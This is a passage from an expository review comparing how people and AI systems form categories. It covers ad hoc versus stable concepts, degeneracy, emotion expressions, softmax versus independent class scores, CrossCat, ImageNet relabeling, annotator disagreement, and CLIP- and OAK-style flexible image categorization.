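new estimate = e + [pₒ / (pₒ + pₑ)] × (o − e)

where e is the expectation, o is the observation, and pₑ and pₒ are their precisions. Someone entering a kitchen might expect a seat 45 centimetres high and see one that looks 60 centimetres high. In good light, with the observation four times as precise as the expectation, the new estimate is 57. In the dark, with the observation only a quarter as precise, it is 48.

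Lynn proposes that goals work by setting these precisions, raising them for features that ought to matter and lowering them for the rest. The features with high precision go into the blend. Lynn's main example is an observer who has never seen an Osprey, an aircraft that has wings like an airplane but can tilt its propellers to take off like a helicopter. The observer wants to understand how it flies, so the propellers and wings matter more than the number of windows. The observer can't predict what they see from any aircraft they already know, but they can from a combination of helicopter and airplane features.

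Lynn implemented the example in a short Python program that uses a vector symbolic architecture, a method that represents features as long lists of numbers. In one common version the numbers are random 1s and −1s. Multiplying two lists entry by entry ties a role to a value, and adding up the results describes a whole thing. With only two roles, the three aircraft would be:

helicopter = propellers × upward + wings × none

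airplane = propellers × forward + wings × fixed

Osprey = propellers × upward + wings × fixed

Long random lists are almost unrelated to one another, so two sums are similar only to the extent that they share pairs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Osprey scores about 0.5 against each of the helicopter and the airplane. A blend that takes the first pair from the helicopter and the second from the airplane scores 1, and a program that minimizes error would keep it.

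Lynn presents the program as a way to show that the mechanism can work in principle, and it includes no data from people. The Osprey example is also an odd illustration of goals at the top of a hierarchy. The goal there is to understand the aircraft, so, as Lynn explains, the source concepts, helicopter and airplane, are the parents of the goal. The light bulb example would be a better test, because the person has the goal before looking at the chair.

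Two features of the model favour a compromise with the traditional view. First, the observer must already know about helicopters and airplanes. Second, Lynn accepts that familiar blends such as "mothership" become "entrenched", so people no longer have to construct them at each use. So on Lynn's account, people retrieve some concepts, including ones that somebody once had to build.

The paper's other main claim is that language models blend differently from people. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its blends are combinations that fit the patterns in its training text. Lynn grants that these combinations can be new and that models have structured internal representations. In Lynn's account, the difference is that a model gets "proxy-goals" from developers and users through training and prompts, while people's goals come from the need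 to keep their bodies going. When a model suggests standing on a chair, Lynn sees it as substituting one word for another, which doesn't prepare it to climb or to notice that the chair wobbles. Lynn adds that people can learn lastingly from a failed attempt, while a model's adjustments within a conversation are temporary.

This compares a theory of people with a description of how engineers build models, so it can't show how much the difference matters in practice. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models did worst where the senses and movement were involved, as Lynn would expect. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue more optimistically that language contains a compressed model of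 the world, from which a powerful enough learner can recover many of the conceptual and causal structures behind human thought. Lynn's argument is strongest for problems that require someone to act and see what happens. Lynn accepts that it applies less to systems that can use tools or control a robot.

### The case for a stable core

Some of the best evidence against the view that people build every concept afresh comes from Barsalou himself. In experiments published in 1982, people read a sentence, then judged as quickly as they could whether something in it had a certain property. They confirmed that a skunk has an unpleasant smell just as quickly when the sentence only said that the skunk was under a large willow as when it mentioned the smell. But they confirmed that a roof can be walked on faster after reading about a roof creaking under a repairman than after reading about one being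 renovated. Barsalou concluded that some properties of a concept come to mind in every context, while others come to mind only in relevant contexts.

Machery, the philosopher who wants psychology to drop the word "concept", uses such findings to defend the view that people rely on stored knowledge. He holds that each kind of concept is a body of knowledge that people retrieve by default, meaning quickly, automatically and whatever the context. He allows that one person may have several of these for dogs, such as a prototype and a causal theory, and that people can draw on further information when a task requires it. But he denies that context determines everything that comes to mind.

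A later experiment by Barsalou appears to support the view that concepts are built when needed. Participants read about two groups of imaginary people, each person with five attributes such as how often they danced, jogged or read the newspaper. Some participants learned that the groups were physical education teachers and current events teachers, and others that they were "Q programmers" and "Z programmers". Those given the teacher labels judged typicality by the one attribute that suited the job, jogging or reading the newspaper, while those given the programmer labels judged it by overall resemblance. Barsalou took this as a sign that the structure of a concept is flexible. Scott objects that only the participants given the programmer labels had to learn new concepts. Everyone already knows something about physical education teachers, and that stored knowledge would make jogging stand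 out from the other attributes.

Philosophers, most forcefully Jerry Fodor, have a more general argument for stable concepts. If one person says that the cat is on the chair and another disagrees, they contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by "cat" and "chair". Similarly, someone who believed yesterday that the chair was broken, and remembers it today, has to think about chairs in the same way both times. Reasoning also requires this stability. The argument "all chairs in this kitchen are sturdy, this is a chair in this kitchen, so it is sturdy" fails if "chair" changes its meaning halfway through.

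### The reply that every concept is ad hoc

Casasanto and Lupyan answer the argument from communication by denying that people need identical ideas to communicate. In their 2011 abstract, they describe all communication as "good enough" and hold that no idea is ever the same twice. Two people can talk usefully about a chair if their ideas of it are similar in the ways that matter to the conversation, and they can notice and repair a misunderstanding when their ideas are too different. Fodor objected to this kind of answer on the grounds that ideas are similar because they share something, so anyone who appeals to similarity still has to say what stays the same. That may be a problem for a theory of meaning, but it is much less of one for psychology, since two recipes for the same soup can be similar without listing exactly the same ingredients.

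The argument from reasoning also requires concepts to be stable only briefly. The inference about the chair works if "chair" keeps its meaning for a few seconds, even if that meaning changes later.

In 2015, Casasanto and Lupyan expanded on their position in the chapter "All concepts are ad hoc concepts". On their view, people seem to retrieve fixed concepts because the cues and circumstances in which they use a concept are often similar. When those change, the concept should change too. Research on musical pitch gives an example. Dutch speakers call notes high and low, while Farsi speakers call them thin and thick. In 2013, Sarah Dolscheid, Casasanto and others asked speakers of both languages to sing back notes while looking at irrelevant lines on a screen. The height of the line affected the notes Dutch speakers sang, and its thickness affected the notes Farsi speakers sang. After a short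 training session in describing notes as thin or thick, Dutch speakers responded to thickness much as Farsi speakers did.

The same reasoning applies to the skunk. Experimenters can't test what comes to mind without any context, so they can only show that a property came to mind in the contexts they tried. Barsalou tried one sentence about a willow tree and one about a stinking neighbourhood, and a skunk might be expected to smell in both. That is a fair objection to the phrase "in every context", but it doesn't explain why the willow sentence brought the smell to mind as readily as the sentence that mentioned the smell, unless people already associated skunks strongly with smell.

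### Stored strength, variable use

Hernández-Conde (2017) argues in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* that the two sides are partly describing different stages. A stored concept is stable, which lets a person add to it over time, while the concept they have in mind on a given occasion depends on the context, which lets them adapt. Barsalou's later theory and a related one by the philosopher Jesse Prinz are similar. Scott describes both as proposing that people retrieve a sparse default concept from long-term memory and then modify it in working memory, the small store that holds what they are thinking about now.

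A simple model shows how this could produce Barsalou's 1982 results. In the model, each property has a stored strength, context can add to it, and the property comes to mind quickly if the total is above 0.6.

| Property | Sentence | Stored strength | Added by context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk smells | Under a willow | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Skunk smells | Stinks up the neighbourhood | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
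| Roof can be walked on | Renovated | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Roof can be walked on | Creaks under a repairman | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The smell comes to mind in either context, while the roof's property comes to mind only when the repairman is mentioned. But the model has no separate core, only properties whose strengths vary and can change with experience. A short training session that strengthened the link between pitch and thickness would produce a result like the one with the Dutch singers. The model also fits the typicality ratings, in which people were consistent about robins and penguins but wavered over birds in between, because small changes in strength matter most for items near a borderline.

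Word meanings provide some independent support. Trott and Bergen (2023) tested whether people store separate senses of a word, as in a dictionary, or whether its meaning varies continuously with context. Their experiments favoured a combination, with distinct senses inside a continuous space of meanings. A person could then store one sense of "chair" for furniture and another for the head of a meeting, while the furniture sense varied between kitchens and cinemas.

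The compromise is easy to accept partly because it could fit almost any result, given enough freedom to choose the strengths and the contributions of context. A context that works against a property would be more informative than those Barsalou used. For example, people could read about a pet skunk whose scent glands a vet has removed, then judge whether skunks smell. If the smell still came to mind just as quickly, that would support Machery's automatic defaults. If people took longer, that would mean context can suppress even the most familiar property, as Casasanto and Lupyan's view implies.

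An image classifier also combines stored weights with learned features that it computes for each photograph. Lynn and colleagues' contrast between concepts that people build in real time and static AI classes therefore holds for the classifier's output, but not for everything inside the network. A person can form a category such as chair-as-stepstool and remember it the next time a bulb burns out, while the classifier can't add to its labels.

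## When several categories fit one percept

According to Lynn and colleagues, several human concepts may validly explain one percept, a property they call degeneracy, whereas an AI system pairs each percept with a single concept. This is the last of the four differences in their table. For example, someone who has stood on a kitchen chair to change a bulb has two concepts that fit it, a seat and a thing to stand on, and both fit even when the chair is in plain view.

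### Sails and oars

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally gathered examples of degeneracy from many levels of living systems. *Multistability and metastability*, a paper on coordination in the brain, describes their examples as ranging from the genetic code, where several triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid, to conversation, where people can convey one message in countless ways.

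*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. A boat with sails and oars has this property because either can move it. A boat with two identical engines is only redundant, and an empty fuel tank would stop both. Degenerate parts usually share some functions and differ in the rest. *Networked buffering* gives the example of a transport fleet whose vehicles can replace one another only for certain tasks.

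The idea also applies to behaviour. In *Degeneracy and Complexity in Neuro-Behavioral Correlates of Team Coordination*, Dodel, Tognoli and Kelso (2020) recorded the brain activity of 16 pairs of people searching simulated buildings together. When a pair entered a room, they had to cover the two corners nearest the door. The leader could go to either corner as long as the follower took the other, so two patterns of movement counted as correct.

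Lynn and colleagues apply the term to concepts by comparing concepts to the sails and oars, and making sense of a percept to moving the boat. The analogy suggests why degeneracy might be useful, since a person whose first way of seeing a chair doesn't help can try another. Evidence that human concepts work this way has to come from studies of people that rule out several other reasons why one thing might get two names.

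### Other reasons for a second answer

Degeneracy, where several concepts fit one percept, is most easily confused with uncertainty. Someone who sees a dark shape in an unlit kitchen may not know whether it is a chair or a stepladder. Only one of these is right, and switching on the light settles which. If the shape is a chair, the concepts "seat" and "step" both still fit it with the light on.

Vagueness concerns the boundary of a single concept. The students who changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture were unsure how far "furniture" extends; they weren't considering a rival concept. Two vague concepts can also share an unclear boundary, as "cup" and "bowl" do in Labov's drawings. A vessel at that boundary may be a poor example of both, whereas degeneracy requires each concept to fit well.

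In a famous ambiguous drawing, viewers see either a duck or a rabbit. They can switch between the two, but the duck's bill becomes the rabbit's ears when they do, so most people can't see both at once. If a percept is what someone perceives on one occasion, the drawing arguably produces two percepts. A kitchen chair doesn't seem to change in this way when a person stops thinking of it as a seat and starts thinking of it as a step. But a change of percept is harder to distinguish from a change of category if, as Barrett and Miller hold, a person's goals shape perception from the start.

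Nested labels are a simpler case. *Multisensory perception constrains the formation of object categories* gives the example of a Labrador, which is also a dog and a domesticated animal. All three labels are correct, but the first implies the others, so they classify the animal in one way at three levels of detail. If nested labels counted as degeneracy, every object would be degenerate and the term would not distinguish any object from another. The paper also describes evidence from Rosch and others that people usually identify an object fastest at the middle level, here "dog".

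### Anger without a scowl

Very different percepts can also fall under one concept, which is the reverse of degeneracy. Biologists sometimes use the word "degeneracy" for both. *Multistability and metastability*, for example, counts it as degeneracy when many patterns of stimulation produce the same percept. Lynn and colleagues' table includes only the case where one percept fits many concepts.

Emotions show the difference well. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that each of six emotions has its own facial expression. A scowl identifies anger only if people scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and rarely scowl for other reasons (specificity). The review found that people do scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that neither condition holds well. Adults in urban cultures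 scowled on average 30% of the time when they were angry, according to Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling*. Barrett put the figure at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019).

The other angry people may smile, laugh or widen their eyes. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied this variety in 604 photographs of actors. Each actor had posed in response to a short scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, and experts recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved. To compare two faces, the researchers used the score

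m = 2 × (movements in both faces) / (movements in the first + movements in the second)

One proposed expression of anger has four movements: a lowered brow, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. An actor who lowered the brow, tightened the lids and dropped the jaw would match two of the four and score 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 0.57. The actors used the predicted expressions with moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. They did not do so for anger, although 128 of the scenarios evoked anger more than any other emotion. The study used still photographs of people acting, so it can't show how often the expressions occur in ordinary life.

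Other researchers think that expressions cluster much more than this suggests. They expect a typical angry face with variations around it, as the prototype account would. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but point to signals from the voice, gaze, posture and touch. Cowen and colleagues (2020) reached the conclusion in their title, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, by using machine learning to study natural behaviour instead of surveys. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate what they meant. Using a neural network trained on the results, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. But that study measures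 what people take an expression to mean, and people could agree that a scowl means anger even if angry people seldom scowl.

The two sides also interpret the same numbers differently. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined earlier studies of six emotions. The average effect size for how often an emotion occurred with its full predicted expression was 0.13, or 0.23 when they included partial expressions. They concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), points out that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology.

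An association can be large by that standard and still be a poor guide to a single face. Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time, scowls in 30% of those moments, and scowls in 5% of all other moments. The probability that a scowl means anger is then

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.4

Seeing the scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 40%, but an observer who concluded that the person was angry would still be wrong more often than right.

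A scowl can therefore suggest anger, confusion or concentration, but in most cases this is probably uncertainty rather than degeneracy. If a man scowling at a crossword is only concentrating, someone who assumes he is angry is mistaken. The scowl would be degenerate only if he were both concentrating and angry, for instance because a badly written clue had annoyed him while he was still trying to solve it.

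### Many pictures, one label

A classifier can also put very different things into one class. If developers label enough smiling faces "anger", a network can learn to classify such faces as anger. The variety within a human category therefore doesn't distinguish people from classifiers. A classifier's relation between percepts and concepts is many-to-one, because many inputs lead to the same class, while each input leads to only one. Lynn and colleagues' table mistakenly calls this relation "one-to-one", which would require a separate class for each picture. In ImageNet, more than a thousand photographs share each class on average.

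The second half of that description is the part that conflicts with degeneracy. To state the conflict exactly, let f(c, x) be how well concept c fits percept x, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect one, and let τ be the lowest fit that counts as good. The number of concepts that fit is

N(x) = the number of concepts c for which f(c, x) ≥ τ

A percept is degenerate if at least two of the observer's concepts fit it and neither contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". A standard classifier reports the class with the highest score, so it names one class whether none, one or several of the observer's concepts fit.

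### Between and beside

Lynn and colleagues illustrate degeneracy with three drones flying in a staggered line. Their system, ECCO, stores spatial relations such as "between" and "beside" as different ranges of likely angles and distances from one object to its neighbours. To classify the middle drone, the system calculates how probable its position would be under each relation, which is called the likelihood. The two likelihoods are equal in this example, so Lynn and colleagues conclude that either word is suitable.

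The tie alone doesn't show whether the drone is a good example of both relations or far from both, since the two likelihoods could be equal in either case. Lynn and colleagues say they model degeneracy as similarity in goodness of fit, but two similar scores can both be low.

Suppose that a perfect example of a relation scores 1 and that, before looking, the observer considers the two relations equally probable. If the likelihoods are both 0.8, the usual rule for updating probabilities gives

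P(between | position) = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

If both likelihoods are 0.01, the rule gives 0.5 again.

| Position of the middle drone | Likelihood under "between" | Likelihood under "beside" | Probability of "between" | Probability of "beside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations fit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither fits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only "between" fits | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

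The formula divides 0.4 by 0.8 in the first row and 0.005 by 0.01 in the second, so both answers are 0.5. Dividing by the denominator, which is called normalizing, makes the probabilities add up to 1 but hides whether the likelihoods were high or low. Normalizing makes sense when exactly one answer can be right, as when an aircraft is either friendly or hostile. A drone can be both between its neighbours and beside them, so the calculation is wrong to treat these categories as mutually exclusive.

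Softmax has the same effect in a neural network. The scores of 4, 3 and 0 for chair, stool and ladder gave probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Subtracting 10 from every score doesn't change those probabilities, although all three scores are now very low. Barrett (2017), in *Pattern Classification Explained*, describes an imaginary phone app that works almost perfectly on meals but labels even a doorknob "food" or "dessert".

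### Separate scores

An engineer can keep the two cases apart by giving each class an output of its own. In place of softmax, the network converts each score z into

qₖ = 1 / [1 + exp(−zₖ)]

which depends only on the score for class k. The three scores of 4, 3 and 0 become 0.98, 0.95 and 0.50. If every score is 10 lower, all three outputs are below 0.003. The network can now report that a picture fits both "chair" and "stool", or that it fits nothing on the list.

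The loss changes as well, because the network has to answer a yes-or-no question for every class:

L = −Σₖ [tₖ ln qₖ + (1 − tₖ) ln(1 − qₖ)]

When a classifier scores each label separately, a photograph that carries two labels has a target of 1 for both, and training raises both scores. Under softmax, raising the probability of one label always takes probability away from the rest. Separate scoring only helps if the people labelling the pictures mark every class that fits, since a missing label counts as a "no". It also doesn't guarantee a low score for an object outside every class, such as a doorknob, because a network can respond strongly to an object unlike any in its training data.

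Once a system has separate scores, it can use its goal to choose among the concepts that fit. A simple rule is to discard every concept whose fit is below a threshold τ and then select the most useful of those left. A pilot who wants to know whether the middle drone can swerve without hitting another might need "between", since that word draws attention to both neighbours. A pilot who wants two drones to photograph the same road from parallel tracks might need "beside". If the system multiplied fit by usefulness instead of filtering first, someone who badly needed something to stand on could be directed to a beanbag, because a concept with a fit of only 0.01 could still win by being useful enough.

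This gives goals a smaller role than in the exemplar model, where a goal changed the weights and so changed how similar the chair was to a stepstool. Here the goal only decides which fitting concept to use, without changing how well each one fits. ECCO breaks a tie with its human partner even more simply, by adopting whichever word the person prefers.

### Two ways to sort a bat

A bat belongs with dolphins because both are mammals, and with eagles because both fly. Most models of category learning can find only one of these groupings, since they divide the animals once and use that division to explain every feature. *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) describes CrossCat, a model that can find several groupings.

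CrossCat takes a table with a row for each animal and a column for each feature. It sorts the columns into groups, then divides the animals separately for each group of features. Given a table of 22 animals, it found one system of categories that separated mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and invertebrates. A second system separated predators of the land, sea and air from their prey. Laying eggs belonged to the first system, and being dangerous to the second. A third group contained some features that were little help in sorting the animals, such as being large.

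The model chooses between possible solutions by weighing simplicity against fit:

P(s, w | D) ∝ P(s) × P(w) × P(D | s, w)

Here D is the table, s is the division of the features into systems, and w is the division of the objects into categories within each system. The first two terms on the right favour fewer systems and categories, and the last favours an accurate description of the data. Shafto and colleagues show the calculation for an artificial table of eight objects and six features. The figures below are logarithms, so the one closest to zero is best.

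| Solution | Simplicity | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, with two categories | −7.78 | −34.35 | −42.13 |
| Two systems, with three and two categories | −21.54 | −19.97 | −41.51 |
| Two systems, with three and four categories | −25.12 | −18.55 | −43.67 |

The second solution is nearly twice as probable as the first and about nine times as probable as the third. In this table, a second system is worth adding because it explains features that the first leaves unexplained, but two further categories explain too little to justify including them.

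To find out whether people do something similar, Shafto and colleagues gave thirty people drawings of eight imaginary bugs that differed in their legs, tails, antennae and other parts. Participants sorted the bugs into groups, then kept re-sorting them in ways that captured something new until they ran out of ideas. One set of bugs contained two unrelated systems of three categories each, and people found both. CrossCat's predictions correlated at 0.91 with how often people produced each sorting, compared with 0.16 for the best of four rival models. In a set with only one underlying system, CrossCat correlated at 0.57, and one rival did better, at 0.76. The calculations used only the few most common sortings, so the exact correlations are not very informative.

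In the second experiment, which used real categories, 25 students sorted the 22 animals and 13 musical instruments as many times as they liked. CrossCat's predictions of which items people would group together had a correlation with their actual groupings of 0.71 for animals and 0.86 for instruments. A model that first chose a set of related features and then sorted by them did almost as well, at 0.70 and 0.85, but CrossCat did better on the pairs where the two models disagreed most. These results support the claim that people use several systems more strongly than the claim that they learn them the way CrossCat does.

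The instructions in both experiments explained that people can sort foods by type or by mealtime, which was a strong hint to look for more than one answer. Ross and Murphy's work on food gives better evidence that people use both kinds of category without prompting. When Ross and Murphy asked people to name categories for individual foods such as a bagel, about 50% of the answers were kinds of food, such as grains, and 42% were situations, such as breakfast.

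Cross-categorization differs slightly from the case of the drones because each concept accounts for a different part of what people know about the object. "Mammal" explains why a bat has lungs and fur, and "flying animal" explains its wings. With the drones, "between" and "beside" are competing descriptions of the same position. The kitchen chair partly resembles both cases, since its flat surface supports describing it as a seat or as a step, while its backrest matters only to the seat.

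CrossCat is also a counterexample to the claim that AI concepts are never degenerate. *Probabilistic Data Analysis with Probabilistic Programming* (2016) presents it as a general method for analysing tables of data, whether or not they relate to psychology. The model discovers categories without labels and places each object in several of them at once. But it has no goals, so a person or another program still has to decide whether the bat's status as a mammal or its ability to fly matters at the moment.

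### Photographs with several right labels

Image classification had a version of this problem, because the original ImageNet labels gave each photograph a single correct answer. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabeled the 50,000 photographs that researchers used to compare models. They used trained networks to propose labels for each photograph, then asked people which were right. This produced about 57,600 labels for about 46,800 photographs, an average of 1.2 each. The best networks of the time predicted the new labels better than the original ImageNet labels did, and some of their apparent errors were second correct answers.

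Most of the extra labels are probably not signs of degeneracy. Another 2020 study, by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, found that more than a fifth of the ImageNet photographs they examined showed more than one object from the label set. A photograph of a desk holding a keyboard and a monitor needs three labels because it shows three things. ImageNet also has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", which are two names for much the same kind of computer. An upturned barrel with plates and glasses on it would be a better example of degeneracy, because "barrel" and "dining table" are both ImageNet classes, both fit the same object, and neither class contains the other.

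Beyer and colleagues also tried replacing softmax with separate outputs, because softmax can raise one label's probability only by lowering others, even when several labels are correct. Another approach keeps softmax but changes the targets. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people about 10,000 small photographs, or about 51 per photograph. They then trained networks to match the proportion of people who chose each label. If 60% of people called a picture a chair and 40% a stool, the targets were 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss was lowest when the network's probabilities matched them. These networks performed better than networks trained on single labels, both on new kinds of pictures and on pictures with small changes designed to cause errors.

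Those proportions still don't separate degeneracy from uncertainty. The photographs were only 32 pixels wide, so many disagreements must have been about blurred animals that were definitely either cats or dogs. Participants also had to choose one label from ten, which discards the same information as normalizing does. A 50-50 split could mean that everyone was guessing, that two groups disagreed, or that everyone thought both labels were right and picked one at random.

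Letting people mark every label that fits would recover some of the information lost when they can choose only one. If 80% accept "barrel" and 80% accept "dining table", at least 60% must have accepted both, because only 20% rejected each label. But if 50% accept each label, anywhere from 0% to 50% could have accepted both, and researchers would need each person's answers as well as the totals to find out how many did.

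### Error or second reading

Researchers who work with text have gone furthest in separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Many of their studies use a task in which people read a short passage and decide whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. Suppose the passage is "Sam and Ana are married" and the second sentence is "Sam is Ana's husband". One reader may decide that the second sentence follows, while another may answer that it could be true or false, since the passage doesn't say that they are married to each other. Both can defend their answers. But a reader who chose "contradicts" after misreading "married" as "unmarried" would have made a mistake.

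In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a two-round procedure to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement. Four people labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. Each of them then judged whether every explanation made sense, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had given it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it. If two different labels for an item both passed this test, they counted the disagreement as genuine. The procedure depends on people being willing to admit mistakes, and four annotators may miss a reading that a fifth would have noticed. But the test is still a good one, because a valid second reading should still look valid to the person who proposed it after they have seen the alternatives.

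More information should reduce disagreement that comes from uncertainty, so people who see a sharper version of a blurred photograph should mostly agree on "cat". It should have little effect on disagreement about the barrel in the earlier example. Asking people whether they also accept the other label should help with the barrel but not with the bookends, where the doubt is about a single boundary.

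Recent work treats disagreement as something for a model to predict. The third Learning with Disagreements competition, held in 2025, used four sets of texts that people had labelled for irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants could predict the distribution of labels across the whole group or the label each annotator would give. The second task uses information that a distribution leaves out. If the same people consistently find the same kind of remark sarcastic, a split vote is more likely to reflect lasting differences between readers than careless mistakes.

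In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, also from 2025, Jingwei Ni and colleagues tested whether language models could predict where people would disagree, without showing them repeated human labels for the items. The models did poorly, even though researchers often use them to produce the majority answer. Training models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can check usually improves their performance, but in this study it made their predictions of disagreement worse.

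## Whether language and vision-language models still use fixed classes

Models that work with language can answer questions about categories their developers never put in a label set, so they avoid the most obvious limit of a standard classifier. For example, a chatbot asked what in the kitchen would be safe to stand on to change a light bulb can suggest the chair, even though no one defined a "things to stand on" class. It is less clear whether these models avoid a classifier's other limits, because a model can accept any question and still represent the chair in the same way each time.

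### Scoring a picture against any phrase

CLIP, the model trained on pictures paired with text, contains two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar, and those for mismatched pairs less similar. A user can then classify a photograph by writing any set of phrases. For a photograph x, the probability of phrase yₖ is

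pₖ = exp[s · cos(f(x), g(yₖ))] / Σⱼ exp[s · cos(f(x), g(yⱼ))]

Here f(x) is the photograph's list, g(yₖ) is the phrase's list, and s is a constant. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose s is 100 and the photograph shows the kitchen chair.

| Phrase | Cosine | Probability | Probability without "a seat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a seat" | 0.27 | 0.88 | – |
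| "something to stand on" | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| "firewood" | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The user chooses these phrases after training, so they are not classes in the sense used so far. Someone who only cares about standing and burning can delete "a seat" and get a different answer. They can also ignore the probabilities and compare the cosines, since the cosine for one phrase doesn't depend on the other phrases.

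The photograph's list, f(x), is the same whatever phrases the user writes. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a single fixed interpretation of the image. Like a standard classifier's learned features, the list may not show whether the chair would hold an adult.

### Sorting the same photographs in several ways

Wang and colleagues built a system called OAK to make the image side flexible too. Their opening example is things to sell at a garage sale, which might include shoes, hats and suitcases, but their tests use simpler ways of sorting, such as by action, location or mood. For each way of sorting, OAK receives sixteen labelled photographs per class for half the classes, plus many unlabelled photographs from all the classes. OAK is not told that "drinking" and "reading" are both actions, so it has to infer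 the sorting principle from the examples, then find and name further groups.

OAK leaves CLIP's weights alone and adds a few extra lists of numbers, called context tokens, to the image network's input:

f_c(x) = f([x, z_c])

Here z_c is the set of tokens for one way of sorting, c. Training adjusts only these tokens, with two objectives. One groups photographs that look alike or share a label. The other matches these groups to names, including names that a language model suggests for the missing classes. Swapping the tokens changes which parts of a picture the network uses. It relied mostly on people's hands when sorting by action, on faces for mood, and on the whole scene for location.

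The table gives the percentage of photographs that each method sorted correctly. The first three columns cover only classes without labelled examples. The last column covers 127 photographs with all three kinds of label, and a photograph counts as correct only if the method got all three right.

| | New actions | New locations | New moods | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with names from a language model | 38.6 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 43.0 |
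| Simple clustering of CLIP's lists | 53.9 | 71.1 | 78.2 | 47.7 |
| CLIP retrained for clustering | 67.8 | 80.8 | 40.6 | 52.3 |
| OAK | 85.1 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 70.3 |

The last column is better evidence than the results on new moods, because a method has to switch between ways of sorting to do well on it. Wang and colleagues emphasize OAK's large lead over two of the other methods on new moods, but simple clustering came within ten points of OAK, and the dataset has only four moods, two of them new. OAK also led on a set of 8,300 computer-generated scenes that could be sorted by texture, colour, shape or number of objects, but it got all four right for only 28.5% of the scenes.

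OAK can put one photograph in both "drinking" and "residential area", much as CrossCat put a bat in two systems of animal categories. But OAK needs separate training for each way of sorting, and a person has to choose the examples. None of the tested categories depends on a goal. A person's mood may be visible in their face, but you can't tell from a photograph of a suitcase whether its owner still wants it.

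Other systems take the grouping criterion in words, so changing it requires only a new sentence. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) describes a system that divides a collection of images according to a written request. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) presents one that captions each picture with the chosen criterion in mind, then has a language model name the groups at three levels of detail. The first system still assigns each picture to exactly one group per request, so when grouping by type of object, it would place an upturned barrel used as a dining table in only one group, such as barrels or tables.

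### Putting the goal in the prompt

A language model still ends with a softmax over a fixed list of tokens, which developers choose before training. But a model with 100,000 tokens can produce 10²⁵ different five-token sequences, so the fixed list barely restricts what it can name.

The bigger change is that the input can include a goal. A language model estimates the probability of the next token given all the text so far, so a goal stated in that text can affect every word of the answer. In an informal trial reported in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) asked language models what one might give someone to celebrate publishing a book. The suggestions included a personalized pen, artwork of the book's cover and jewellery with a literary theme. The paper also describes a test that used a captioning model to search for improvised umbrellas and found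 pictures of animals sheltering under leaves and mushrooms.

A prompt can also change how specific a name is. People usually name things at a middle level of specificity, calling a Labrador a dog, but experts often use more specific names in their own field. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that two vision-language models also favoured the middle level, and that prompting them to answer with expertise shifted their naming the way expertise does in people.

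None of this shows that the models construct the categories when asked. Lists of presents for writers are common on the web, so a model may have learned this category during training, just as someone who says that pet birds talk may be remembering a parrot. Experiments that give familiar words an arbitrary new role avoid this problem, because the training text can't have contained the answer.

### How context changes the representation of a word

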